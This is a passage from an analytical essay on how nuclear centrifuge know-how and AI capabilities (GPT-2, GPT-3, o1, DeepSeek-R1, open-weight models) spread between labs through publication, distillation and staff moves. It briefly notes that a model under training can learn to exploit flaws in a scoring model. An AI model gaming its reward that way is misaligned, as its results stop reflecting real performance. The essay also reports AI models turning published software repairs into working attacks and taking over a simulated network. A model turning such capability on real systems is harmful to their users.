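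Kemp argues that the drawings Khan stole probably slowed Pakistan down. They were incomplete, and they described an advanced machine that was much harder to make than the ones most countries start with. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, adds that Urenco had already abandoned the design before Khan took it, and that the plans didn't include the designers' reasons for their choices. Pakistan dropped a simpler project to follow the stolen design. Kemp estimates that its machine took six years, compared with an average of about two for unaided programmes.

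That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average comes largely from countries with more industry than Pakistan had in the 1970s. Pakistan on its own might well have needed more than two years. Kemp also concedes that black-market help may have brought programmes more money and more support from political leaders. A president can conclude from stolen European drawings that the goal is within reach, even if the engineers find them hard to use.

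Iran's record is just as hard to interpret. Iran told the IAEA that it started its programme in 1985 and obtained drawings in about 1987, and that the phase devoted to getting a centrifuge to operate lasted until 1997. Kemp believes Iran would almost certainly have succeeded alone, and blames poor designs for much of the trouble. But Iran needed a decade even with drawings and imported parts, so it may have had less engineering capacity than his argument assumes. Countries that turn to the black market are probably the ones least able to manage without it, so their slow progress doesn't prove that the help was worthless.

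Outside help did not make up for what Libya lacked. The Libyans told inspectors that they had failed to produce a working centrifuge despite assistance from a European expert. They then bought large numbers of centrifuge components from Khan's network, along with equipment for a workshop. IAEA inspectors found all of it still in its boxes in January 2004.

Kemp accepts that foreign help shortened the time to a useful capability in two countries, Iraq and South Africa. In both, the help came from highly experienced German engineers. Nuclear Engineering International reports that at least two experts from a German firm that had worked with Urenco gave Iraq blueprints and design know-how. The most useful foreign help therefore came from people who had built centrifuges, as it had in 1957.

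Montgomery concludes that Khan's network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons overall. It steered customers towards a difficult machine, and it made them easier to detect because they used the same parts and American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated the network. In 2003 the agencies were able to follow a shipment for Libya from the factory to the point where they stopped the ship. Libya gave up its programme that December.

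North Korea fits this argument least well. It chose a better design than Iran and Libya had, and it moved quickly to make the parts itself, probably by 2009. Montgomery points out that its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not help it get its first bomb sooner. But he accepts that the centrifuges have no doubt enlarged the stockpile, so the network did help a customer that could build on what it had bought.

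## GPT-2 and GPT-3: published method, scarce computing power

Governments that built centrifuges from Zippe's reports still needed workshops and years of practice. A published method is more useful in AI, because researchers can turn much of it into code. Running that code at full scale is harder, since training a large model can take thousands of expensive chips. OpenAI announced GPT-2 and GPT-3 fifteen months apart, but outsiders took much longer to match GPT-3, which needed about a hundred times as much computing power.

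GPT-2 and GPT-3 were language models, programs that learn from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts a model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without repeating the training.

### GPT-2 and the students who rebuilt it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. The accompanying paper described the model's design and how the team had collected its training text. But OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It released only the smallest of four versions, about a twelfth of that size. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November,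 when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained a full-size model by June, using free computing time from Google. Leahy planned to publish it but decided not to after talking to OpenAI staff. The model turned out to be much weaker than the original. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own version. They had collected a similar dataset, adapted existing code and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing donated by Google.

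Withholding the weights had therefore delayed a public copy by about six months. Leahy's weak result suggests that the paper left out something important, although one attempt isn't enough to tell what.

Copying became even easier in September, when the chipmaker Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a set of programs for training large models of this type. Gokaslan later told the researcher Toby Shevlane that a high-school student could rebuild GPT-2 with this code and enough money. The software did work that its users would otherwise have had to learn to do, like the machines that replaced "golden hands" in DNA laboratories.

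### The long wait for an open GPT-3

GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI again published the design, along with the training settings, but this time it released no weights. Outsiders could use the model only through OpenAI's online service.

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, examines what happened next through case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier did most of the research between April and August 2022 and consulted about thirty experts, more than half of whom had worked on large language models.

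How long it took to replicate GPT-3 depends on what counts as a comparable success. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, finished training a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. It published nothing about Gopher for another year, so outsiders could not have known how quickly it had caught up. The first deliberate replication of GPT-3 was OPT-175B, which Meta released 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Researchers could apply to download its weights.

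Cottier counted OPT-175B as equal to GPT-3 because it scored only about 2 per cent lower on average across 14 benchmarks. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse overall. If so, people outside OpenAI waited more than 23 months for an open model equal to GPT-3.

The table gives Cottier's estimates of what each model required, with 90 per cent confidence ranges for the costs.

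| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total computing cost, including trial and error | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips explain much of the fall in cost. Meta's could perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, compared with 125 trillion for OpenAI's, and cloud customers paid about the same to rent either kind. Meta also reported using 47 per cent of its chips' top speed, while the figure for GPT-3 was 21 per cent. Together these give

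(312 × 0.47) / (125 × 0.21) ≈ 5.6,

so an hour's rent bought between five and six times as much training. The figure is rough, because developers may measure the share of top speed in different ways. Still, a laboratory could have made much of this saving simply by waiting two years, without learning anything from OpenAI.

### Three ways to get a comparable model

Cottier distinguishes several ways developers obtained such models. Replication means training a model of the same design from scratch and getting within 2 per cent of the original's performance. Incremental research means making a fairly small change to a known method and getting a comparable or better model. Open publication means making the model itself available to others.

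Incremental research dominated at first. Cottier identified nine GPT-3-like models that developers produced this way before OPT-175B, none with widely available weights. Gopher, for example, was larger than GPT-3, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, gave its model a bigger vocabulary. Developers who can copy a result often prefer to improve on it, because a copy attracts less attention. Counting only exact replications would therefore have made GPT-3 look much harder to match than it was.

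Open publication became the main way these models spread once OPT-175B was released. Cottier thinks more people soon had access to its weights than had ever helped build a similar model. The study found no case of a stolen or leaked model, though a fully successful theft would leave no trace.

The published details helped modestly. Rethink Priorities estimates that knowing all of a model's training settings saves about 8 per cent (range 1 to 20 per cent) of the computing needed to replicate it. A lack of public training code delayed Meta by perhaps two weeks. The delay was about two months for EleutherAI, a collective of mostly software engineers and hobbyists that Leahy co-founded in July 2020 to build a public GPT-3.

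Published methods could occasionally reduce the amount of computing needed. In March 2022 DeepMind reported that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculates that a model designed according to this finding could match GPT-3 with about 15 billion parameters and a third of the computing.

### What publicity and delay changed

DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3, but Cottier thinks they were not convinced that such models would be so useful or that making them larger would improve them so predictably. Cottier therefore ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up its imitators, ahead of donated computing power and free software tools.

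The paper attracted little notice at first. OpenAI had deliberately made it boring and did not publish the blog post that usually accompanied a major result. For about six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their eventual peak. They rose sharply in mid-July, when early users of the online service began posting examples of working software the model had written. The method had not changed, but a demonstration was easier to appreciate than a table of test scores.

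Cottier's best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on larger models by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" but that DeepMind had begun building larger models before GPT-3 appeared. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought researchers found GPT-3 impressive as engineering rather than surprising. Cottier could not separate the effects of inside knowledge, the paper and the later excitement. So even if GPT-3 did speed up the work, the estimate is weak evidence about the effect of feasibility knowledge alone.

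Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both seem to have waited partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Rethink Priorities says the delays probably slowed others significantly, but gives no figure. A delay can slow only those who would have acted on the news, not a laboratory already working on the same idea. A senior member of OpenAI recalled the wait as nerve-racking because another laboratory might publish first. Cottier doubts that anyone was that close, and guesses that an independent discovery would have taken another six months.

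### Computing power as the main barrier

Cottier concludes that limited access to computing power was the main obstacle for most would-be imitators, even confident ones, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right engineering experience. In a typical project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with a range of 3 to 81. Cottier is 85 per cent confident that in the two years after GPT-3 appeared, every publicly known model of its class came from an AI company with more than $10 million, sometimes in partnership with a university or a state body.

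Money and skill could partly replace each other, because tacit knowledge reduced the amount of computing a group wasted. A group with about $2 million for computing could not afford many failed runs, so it would have needed staff and equipment that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, four people with two years' experience of training fairly large models might have been enough.

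EleutherAI is the test case for this argument. The cloud company CoreWeave gave the group free computing, and in February 2022 the group announced a model with 20 billion parameters that was much weaker than GPT-3. Sid Black, who did most of the work, put the chance that the team had the skill for a full replication at 40 to 50 per cent, and said the team never got enough chips. Cottier thought even this estimate was overconfident. A commenter on the study disagreed with both, claiming that EleutherAI could have replicated GPT-3 but chose not to. If so, the lack of a replication is weaker evidence about the cost of computing than it appears. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a group is unable to reach a goal or has lost interest in it, and by 2022 other models had made a plain copy of GPT-3 less worthwhile. The commenter's claim doesn't affect the main comparison with GPT-2, which two graduates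 copied with $50,000 worth of computing.

Cottier doubted how far the findings would generalise. They come from a few models of one narrow type, many estimates span a factor of ten, and many conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. When a reader asked about this, Cottier guessed that the probabilities assigned to the broader claims would shift by about 20 percentage points on average if the cases were unrepresentative.

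The same reader pointed out that in 2022 much smaller companies produced rivals to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 within months. Cottier replied that one of these, Stable Diffusion, had taken about a sixth as much computing power to train as GPT-3, on chips up to six times as efficient. Training it could therefore have been up to 36 times cheaper. The example fits the view that computing power was the main barrier, but it also suggests that the long wait for an open GPT-3 was unusual.

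### When publishing helps defenders

OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 set off an argument about whether AI researchers should publish results that others could misuse. Many who favoured openness borrowed a principle from computer security, where experts often publicise a flaw in a program so that its makers will fix it. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe accepted in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that disclosure often favours defenders of software, but argued that nobody should assume the same of AI research.

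On their account, publication helps attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to use it. It helps defenders a lot if many people will look for a countermeasure, an effective one exists, and it can reach everyone who needs it. A software company can often send a fix to millions of computers, but there is no equivalent fix for people's readiness to believe a convincing fake.

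A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how these conditions interact. Let H be the harm if attackers have a technique and nobody is prepared for it. Let p be the probability that they get it without publication, and b the share of the harm that defenders can prevent once they have read about it. If defenders can do nothing until then, publication reduces the expected harm when

(1 − b) × H < p × H, or b > 1 − p.

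For a software flaw with p = 0.5 and b = 0.9, publication cuts the expected harm from 0.5H to 0.1H. For a technique that produces fake news articles, with the same p but b of only 0.2, publication raises the harm from 0.5H to 0.8H. But if attackers are almost certain to get that technique anyway, with p = 0.9, publication slightly reduces the harm, from 0.9H to 0.8H, even though the defence is weak.

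GPT-2's staged release makes some sense in these terms. The students proved that OpenAI could not keep p low for long, but OpenAI did give several universities early access to study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text. The delay was useful only insofar as this work improved the defences.

The argument applies to the paper as well as the weights. Shevlane noted in 2020 that some researchers who worried about risk thought the GPT-3 paper was more dangerous than the model, because it showed so many people what scale could achieve. Attackers could rarely afford the computing power to apply that lesson, but other AI developers could.

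Even the software example is less reassuring now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 study of Firefox repairs that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, turned such repairs into working attacks for about $1,000 each. This matters under Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions because attackers can now learn from a repair before it reaches users.

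### The lag in 2026

Researchers now measure how far these open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose weights are not released. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months, up from three in its October 2025 study. For each day from January to late May, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. When they required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag rose to six months.

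More recent figures are in the same range. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had achieved. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time people need for them. In the same data, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

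The lag varies with the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that a newer open-weight model was six to seven months behind by October. The two groups used different tests, so this does not establish that the gap had widened again.

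Epoch AI gives two reasons why its general estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models, so outsiders can't include those in the comparison.

Even a lag of six months or more is far shorter than the 23 months for GPT-3, although leading companies now publish less about their methods. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the GPT-3 figure is the time it took to match a single exceptional model, while the other is an average over many releases. But far more companies now have the chips and experience to train large models. Some also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

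Computing power may still determine whether Chinese companies keep up. On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences when overseas data centres supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced American computing power. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

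A longer interval between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Suppose every Moonshot model is three months behind when it appears and closed models improve steadily. With a release every six months, the company is between three and nine months behind, or six on average. With a release once a year, the average rises to nine months and the maximum to fifteen. If other companies released open-weight models in between, the best open-weight model would fall behind by less.

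The Business Times reports that Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, is behind schedule on a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. In the meantime, it has released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets this model match models three or four times as large.

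## OpenAI's o1 and its successors elsewhere: a demonstration without a recipe

Developers who wanted to match GPT-3 had a paper that set out its design and training settings. OpenAI gave no such details when it announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It published test results and a few examples of the model's work, and let customers use an early version, o1-preview. Ten weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, and within six months Alibaba, Google and Anthropic had done so too. Few episodes in AI come as close to a test of what developers can do when they know a goal is feasible but have no published method, although OpenAI revealed a little more than the fact that it had succeeded.

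### What OpenAI disclosed

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Ordinary models already did better on some problems when users told them to work step by step, a trick that Willison (2024) traces to a May 2022 paper in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI went further and trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely.

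OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, up from 12 per cent for the company's previous model. Two graphs showed accuracy rising steadily, one with the amount of reinforcement learning and the other with the computing used on each answer, which OpenAI called thinking time. Both graphs plotted computing on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing by about the same factor.

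The announcement also included several complete chains of thought, on problems such as breaking a cipher, in which the model would start on one approach, drop it and try another. Ordinary users saw only a summary of the model's chain of thought, though they paid for all of it. OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the full text, and Willison took this to mean that the company didn't want other developers to train their models on it. OpenAI did not disclose which problems it trained the model on, how it scored attempts or how much computing it used.

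### Who followed, and when

| Release | Model | Developer | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba's Qwen team | 77 |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 165 |

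The replication lag depends on which OpenAI model one takes as the target. On the AIME, a mathematics exam, rivals took 11 weeks or less to match o1-preview and about four months to match the full o1. QwQ solved 50 per cent of the problems, more than o1-preview's 45 per cent but far fewer than the full o1. R1 solved 79.8 per cent, and the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December solved 79.2 per cent, according to Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*. R1 scored somewhat lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5 per cent to o1's 75.7. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* reports that early users tended to find R1 a little weaker than o1.

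The starting date matters even more. OpenAI apparently had its first success with this kind of training by November 2023, when reports of it leaked. About a year then passed before anyone else released a comparable model. OpenAI kept the work secret for most of that year, and the first imitator appeared only ten weeks after the secrecy ended.

### Ten months of rumours

The leak came during a struggle over OpenAI's leadership. Reporters learned that a project called Q* had solved certain mathematical problems when given vast computing resources. In the summer of 2024, further reports described a project called Strawberry. Outsiders could guess from these reports that OpenAI was training models to reason, but they could not tell whether the method added five percentage points to an exam score or sixty. No outsider released a comparable model in the ten months before OpenAI announced o1.

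The rumours may also have pointed people towards the wrong method. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who followed the rumours closely, wrote in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, just after the release, that Q* was probably a search through a tree of possible reasoning steps. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, later said that a well-known form of tree search was a dead end that imitators needed to avoid. Hendrycks thought that more useful details had leaked through conversations at parties in San Francisco.

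### Did the release show that the approach was worth the money?

An AI safety researcher, relying on an unnamed source, later said that OpenAI's staff had believed other leading companies had already worked out something similar to o1. According to this account, those companies were well behind. They had not tried very hard to copy OpenAI's work because they weren't sure how important it was or how good the results were. OpenAI had kept the improvements to itself for some time, and releasing them helped its rivals much more than its staff expected.

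This is hearsay from a single source, but others described the effect in similar terms. Hendrycks, quoted in Second Thoughts, wrote that "the proof-of-concept from OpenAI did most of the heavy lifting" and that it led to teams dedicated to replication, though he was not inside any of the companies that formed such teams. Around the end of 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works", but he had an obvious interest in portraying rivals as copyists.

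OpenAI's graphs may have been as important as the exam scores. A laboratory that tries reinforcement learning and sees a small improvement, then slowing progress, has to decide whether to keep funding the work. The graphs gave it a reason to continue because they showed accuracy still rising after large increases in computing. In the earlier model of repeated failures, knowing that the goal was feasible also increased persistence.

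The announcement also contained hints about the method. One analyst argued in late 2024 that OpenAI had leaked enough to "tightly constrain the space of possibilities", and identified four candidate methods.

- The developer could generate many attempts, keep the successful ones and train on those.
- It could train a second model to score each step of the reasoning, and reward the first model accordingly.
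- It could use such scores to guide a search, then train the model to reproduce what the search found.
- It could splice wrong and right attempts together into examples of self-correction.

Some readers also inferred from o1's results that OpenAI had trained it mainly on problems with checkable answers. The model improved most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, while testers did not prefer it for some writing tasks.

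If these hints cut ten equally likely approaches to four, a laboratory trying them in random order would need (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5 tries on average instead of 5.5. But even experts could misread the hints. Lambert thought that o1 probably generated and scored several candidates for each step, and that an open copy would need good models for grading individual steps. Lambert also expected o1 to be harder to copy than ChatGPT. Four months later, DeepSeek published a simpler recipe based on grading only the final answer and its format. OpenAI has never published its own recipe, so Lambert may have been right about o1. Still, other laboratories did not need the more complicated system, and one that followed Lambert's reading could have wasted months on it. The news that reinforcement learning worked was probably more useful than the hints about how OpenAI had done it.

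### Did the followers train on o1's answers?

Distillation could explain fast imitation without much independent research. A developer with access to o1, which OpenAI was selling, could train its own model on o1's solutions without finding out how OpenAI produced them.

A group based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried both routes. In October 2024 it published a first attempt to reproduce o1, which used tree search to produce long solutions that included mistakes and corrections. In November, *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported a shortcut, which was to train an open-weight mathematics model made by Alibaba on tens of thousands of long solutions collected from OpenAI's models. The trained model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, while o1-preview solved 12.

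A difference of one problem in 30 could easily be chance. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, explains that the group had distilled o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o1-preview. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, o1-mini solved 21 of the same problems, so the student model did not outperform the model it learned from. But the group showed that hiding the raw reasoning did not prevent distillation, since they could prompt o1-mini to expand its summaries into longer solutions. They did this within ten weeks, so distillation could in principle account for the first wave of imitators.

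Huang and colleagues claimed that distillation was widespread among developers who said they had replicated o1, and that few admitted it. They offered no direct evidence about any particular company. Instead, they scored seven projects for openness on their own 100-point scale. DeepSeek's November preview got 20, a model from the Chinese company Kunlun got 0, and their own paper got the highest score, 79. A low score meant that outsiders couldn't tell how a model had learned to reason, which could be because of distillation or ordinary commercial secrecy.

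In January 2025 news organisations reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 OpenAI sent a House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of continuing to distil American models and of disguising its access to them. Even if DeepSeek was doing this in 2026, that would not establish how it trained R1 in 2024.

When the journal *Nature* reviewed DeepSeek's paper, the company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. But R1 was built on a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, that had learned from ordinary web pages, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

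This base model's training data ends in July 2024, two months before the public could use o1. The web pages in it could therefore have included answers from GPT-4 and similar models, but not chains of thought from o1. DeepSeek could only have added those later, and its account of the training rules that out. It trained a first version, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers, without showing it any worked examples at this stage. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek then made the final R1 more readable using examples from R1-Zero that human annotators and another DeepSeek model had rewritten.

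DeepSeek has not released its training data, so nobody outside the company can confirm its denial that R1 learned from OpenAI's examples. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure it had not. But he said other laboratories' attempts to repeat the recipe suggested it was good enough without those examples. Their results make DeepSeek's denial more believable but don't prove it.

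Distillation became much easier once R1 itself was public, because DeepSeek allowed anyone to download the model and displayed its full chain of thought. Guo and colleagues measured how well the reasoning transferred by comparing two versions of an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 47 per cent on the AIME, while the version trained on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared, mostly R1's own solutions, scored 72.6 per cent. A developer that started in February 2025 could therefore follow a published recipe, use R1 itself or train another model on R1's solutions. Developers that started in September 2024 had none of these options, so the two groups' speeds are not comparable.

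### A method older than the demonstration

DeepSeek had published the core of its method seven months before OpenAI announced o1. In February 2024 Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a cheaper form of reinforcement learning for language models. Earlier methods trained a second large model to predict how good an answer was likely to be. GRPO instead has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another. If answer *i* receives a reward rᵢ, its advantage is

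Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model answers a question 16 times, the number DeepSeek used for R1. Four answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works best with problems the model can solve some of the time, and a stronger base model can learn from harder problems.

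DeepSeek knew without OpenAI's help that reinforcement learning could improve mathematical reasoning, but its early results gave little sign of what was coming. Shao and colleagues used it to raise a small model's score on a standard set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. When the model answered each problem many times, its most common answer was right more often than before training, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not improve. They concluded that training had made the model more reliable at things it could already do, and did not seem to have enhanced its "fundamental capabilities".

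They thought better training problems and more varied attempts might change this. Even so, a manager who read the paper in the spring of 2024 would have had little reason to risk the company on its method. OpenAI's announcement didn't provide a method, but it suited DeepSeek unusually well because it provided confidence in how far a method like DeepSeek's could go, which DeepSeek had lacked.

The later training was longer, at 10,400 steps, and R1-Zero also started from a far larger and better base model. DeepSeek scored its answers with fixed rules instead of a trained model, partly because a model under training can learn to exploit flaws in another model's scoring. The chains of thought kept getting longer as training continued. The company had first tried the approach on a model with 30 billion parameters, and the promising results allowed it to "confidently scale up". This pilot gave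 DeepSeek its own evidence that the approach was feasible, in addition to o1. Guo and colleagues don't give the pilot's date, so o1, released in September 2024, may have prompted it or may have come later and changed little at DeepSeek.

The final stages were cheap. R1-Zero occupied 512 chips for about 198 hours, which at $2 an hour for each chip comes to

512 × 198 × $2 ≈ $203,000.

DeepSeek puts the total cost of R1 at $294,000, excluding salaries, the pilot and the base model, which itself cost roughly $6 million. Computing power was therefore a much smaller obstacle for a company that already had a strong base model than it had been for GPT-3's imitators. Several companies could have afforded the experiment at any time in 2024, so lack of confidence is a more plausible reason for the year without imitators.

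### What the dates can settle

The releases came close together. Suppose that, without o1, each of the four other developers in the table had been equally likely to release its first reasoning model on any day in the following two years, independently of the rest. The chance that all four would do so within 165 days is

(165 / 730)⁴ ≈ 0.003.

So something probably made the developers move together. OpenAI's release is the obvious candidate, but by late 2024 they also all had better base models and cheaper computing than a year earlier, and could read the same published research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that several companies could temporarily produce good reasoning models because this kind of training was still at an early and inexpensive stage. Imitators would have found the same task harder a year later, when the leaders were spending more on it.

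The three explanations also fit some models better than others. DeepSeek released the base model for R1 only in December 2024, so R1 could hardly have appeared much earlier, with or without o1. The base model's release date doesn't explain the company's November preview, which is better evidence of a reaction to o1. Second Thoughts guesses that DeepSeek began serious work only after OpenAI's announcement, but found no information on when it started, and Hendrycks pointed out that DeepSeek's papers from earlier in 2024 already pursued this direction.

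Google and Anthropic are harder still to judge. Early in 2025 Hendrycks thought it safe to assume that almost every leading company had a model at o1's level internally. This is consistent with the report that rivals were far behind in September, since four months had passed. But if Google already had a working model by then, o1 may have influenced only when Google released it. Anthropic came last of the four, perhaps because it was short of computing power for its existing customers or did not want to speed up this part of the race.

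The release of o1 probably brought the other models forward by some months. The companies were able to build them but had not made them a priority, and a November preview followed by a cluster of releases is hard to explain as coincidence. Distillation may have helped some of the less open projects, but it is a poor explanation for R1, the only follower that published a detailed recipe that others then got to work.

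### Misjudging how close rivals are

If OpenAI's staff did overestimate their competitors, they made the same kind of mistake as Leo Szilard, who feared a German bomb that was nowhere near completion. The mistake matters because it makes a release seem to give up less of a company's lead than it does. A company that expects a rival to release a similar model in three months whatever it does will think that releasing first gives up at most three months of its lead. If the rival would have needed eighteen months, and the release cuts this to four, the company has given up fourteen.

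Companies have poor information for such estimates. People who have made a method work may find it obvious in hindsight and assume that capable researchers elsewhere have found it too. Secrecy makes that assumption hard to correct, because a rival that has not tried an approach looks the same from outside as one that has succeeded and told nobody. Companies can just as easily underestimate a rival. Anyone who took DeepMind's silence about Gopher as a sign that the company was behind would have been wrong.

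### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic revealed less in a later demonstration. In April 2026 it announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier ones. In the British AI Security Institute's tests, it was the first model to take over a small simulated company network from start to finish. Anthropic allowed only selected organisations to use the model, to find and repair flaws in their software. Other developers thus learned that such ability was possible, but had little opportunity to study or distil the model.

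OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level on the institute's tests within about a month. Planning, training and testing a large model takes longer than that, so OpenAI must have had most of this ability before Anthropic's announcement. The news might have influenced how OpenAI tested its model or restricted access to it, but not whether the model could hack. The July and October estimates of how far open-weight models lag in hacking show no sign of a sudden rush to catch up after April.

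The comparison with o1 suggests that a demonstration matters most when rivals have neglected an approach. In 2024 reinforcement learning for long chains of thought was a separate technique that a company could choose not to fund. Models' skill at hacking seems to have come largely from general improvements in programming and carrying out long tasks, which every leading developer was already funding. An announcement could still have led some of them to put more effort into hacking specifically, but none has published records of when it assigned staff and computing to that work, which would be needed to detect such a change.

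## Staff moves and secrecy at AI companies

OpenAI could hide the method behind o1 from its customers, but the people who had developed it were free to leave. In a staff memo of 30 June 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, listed eleven recruits to a new AI laboratory. Seven came from OpenAI, including Trapit Bansal, whom Zuckerberg described as a co-creator of OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models. Meta was paying for what these people knew beyond the published papers, since DeepSeek had already shown that reasoning models were feasible and published one method that worked five months earlier.

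### What a researcher remembers

Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them even if they copy no files. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, the most sought-after have good judgement about what to work on, have managed very large experiments and can attract other scientists. They also remember which directions their old employer abandoned, which ones worked, and how large the gains were. They can share these facts in a conversation, but judgement is mostly tacit and takes longer to teach.

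A new colleague can shorten a laboratory's search just by naming approaches that failed elsewhere. In the earlier example of ten equally likely approaches, one of which works, a laboratory needed 5.5 tries on average. If the colleague can rule out five, the average falls to (5 + 1) / 2 = 3. At two months a try, the laboratory saves five months on average, even though the colleague hasn't revealed what the old employer uses.

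Knowing the size of a gain helps when a laboratory has enough chips to try only one of two changes at full scale. Suppose one change would cut training costs by 30 per cent and the other by 1 per cent, but the laboratory can't tell from small tests which is better. Picking at random gives an expected saving of (30 + 1) / 2 = 15.5 per cent. If a new employee remembers both figures from a previous job, the laboratory can pick the better change and save 30 per cent.

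Knowing about a past failure can also mislead people. American officials dismissed the centrifuge because one laboratory had failed with it, and a researcher could bring a similar judgment to a new employer. Early in 2024, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning produced modest gains on a small model, but within a year it produced much larger gains on a stronger one. A researcher who left DeepSeek between those two results might have persuaded a rival not to try the approach.

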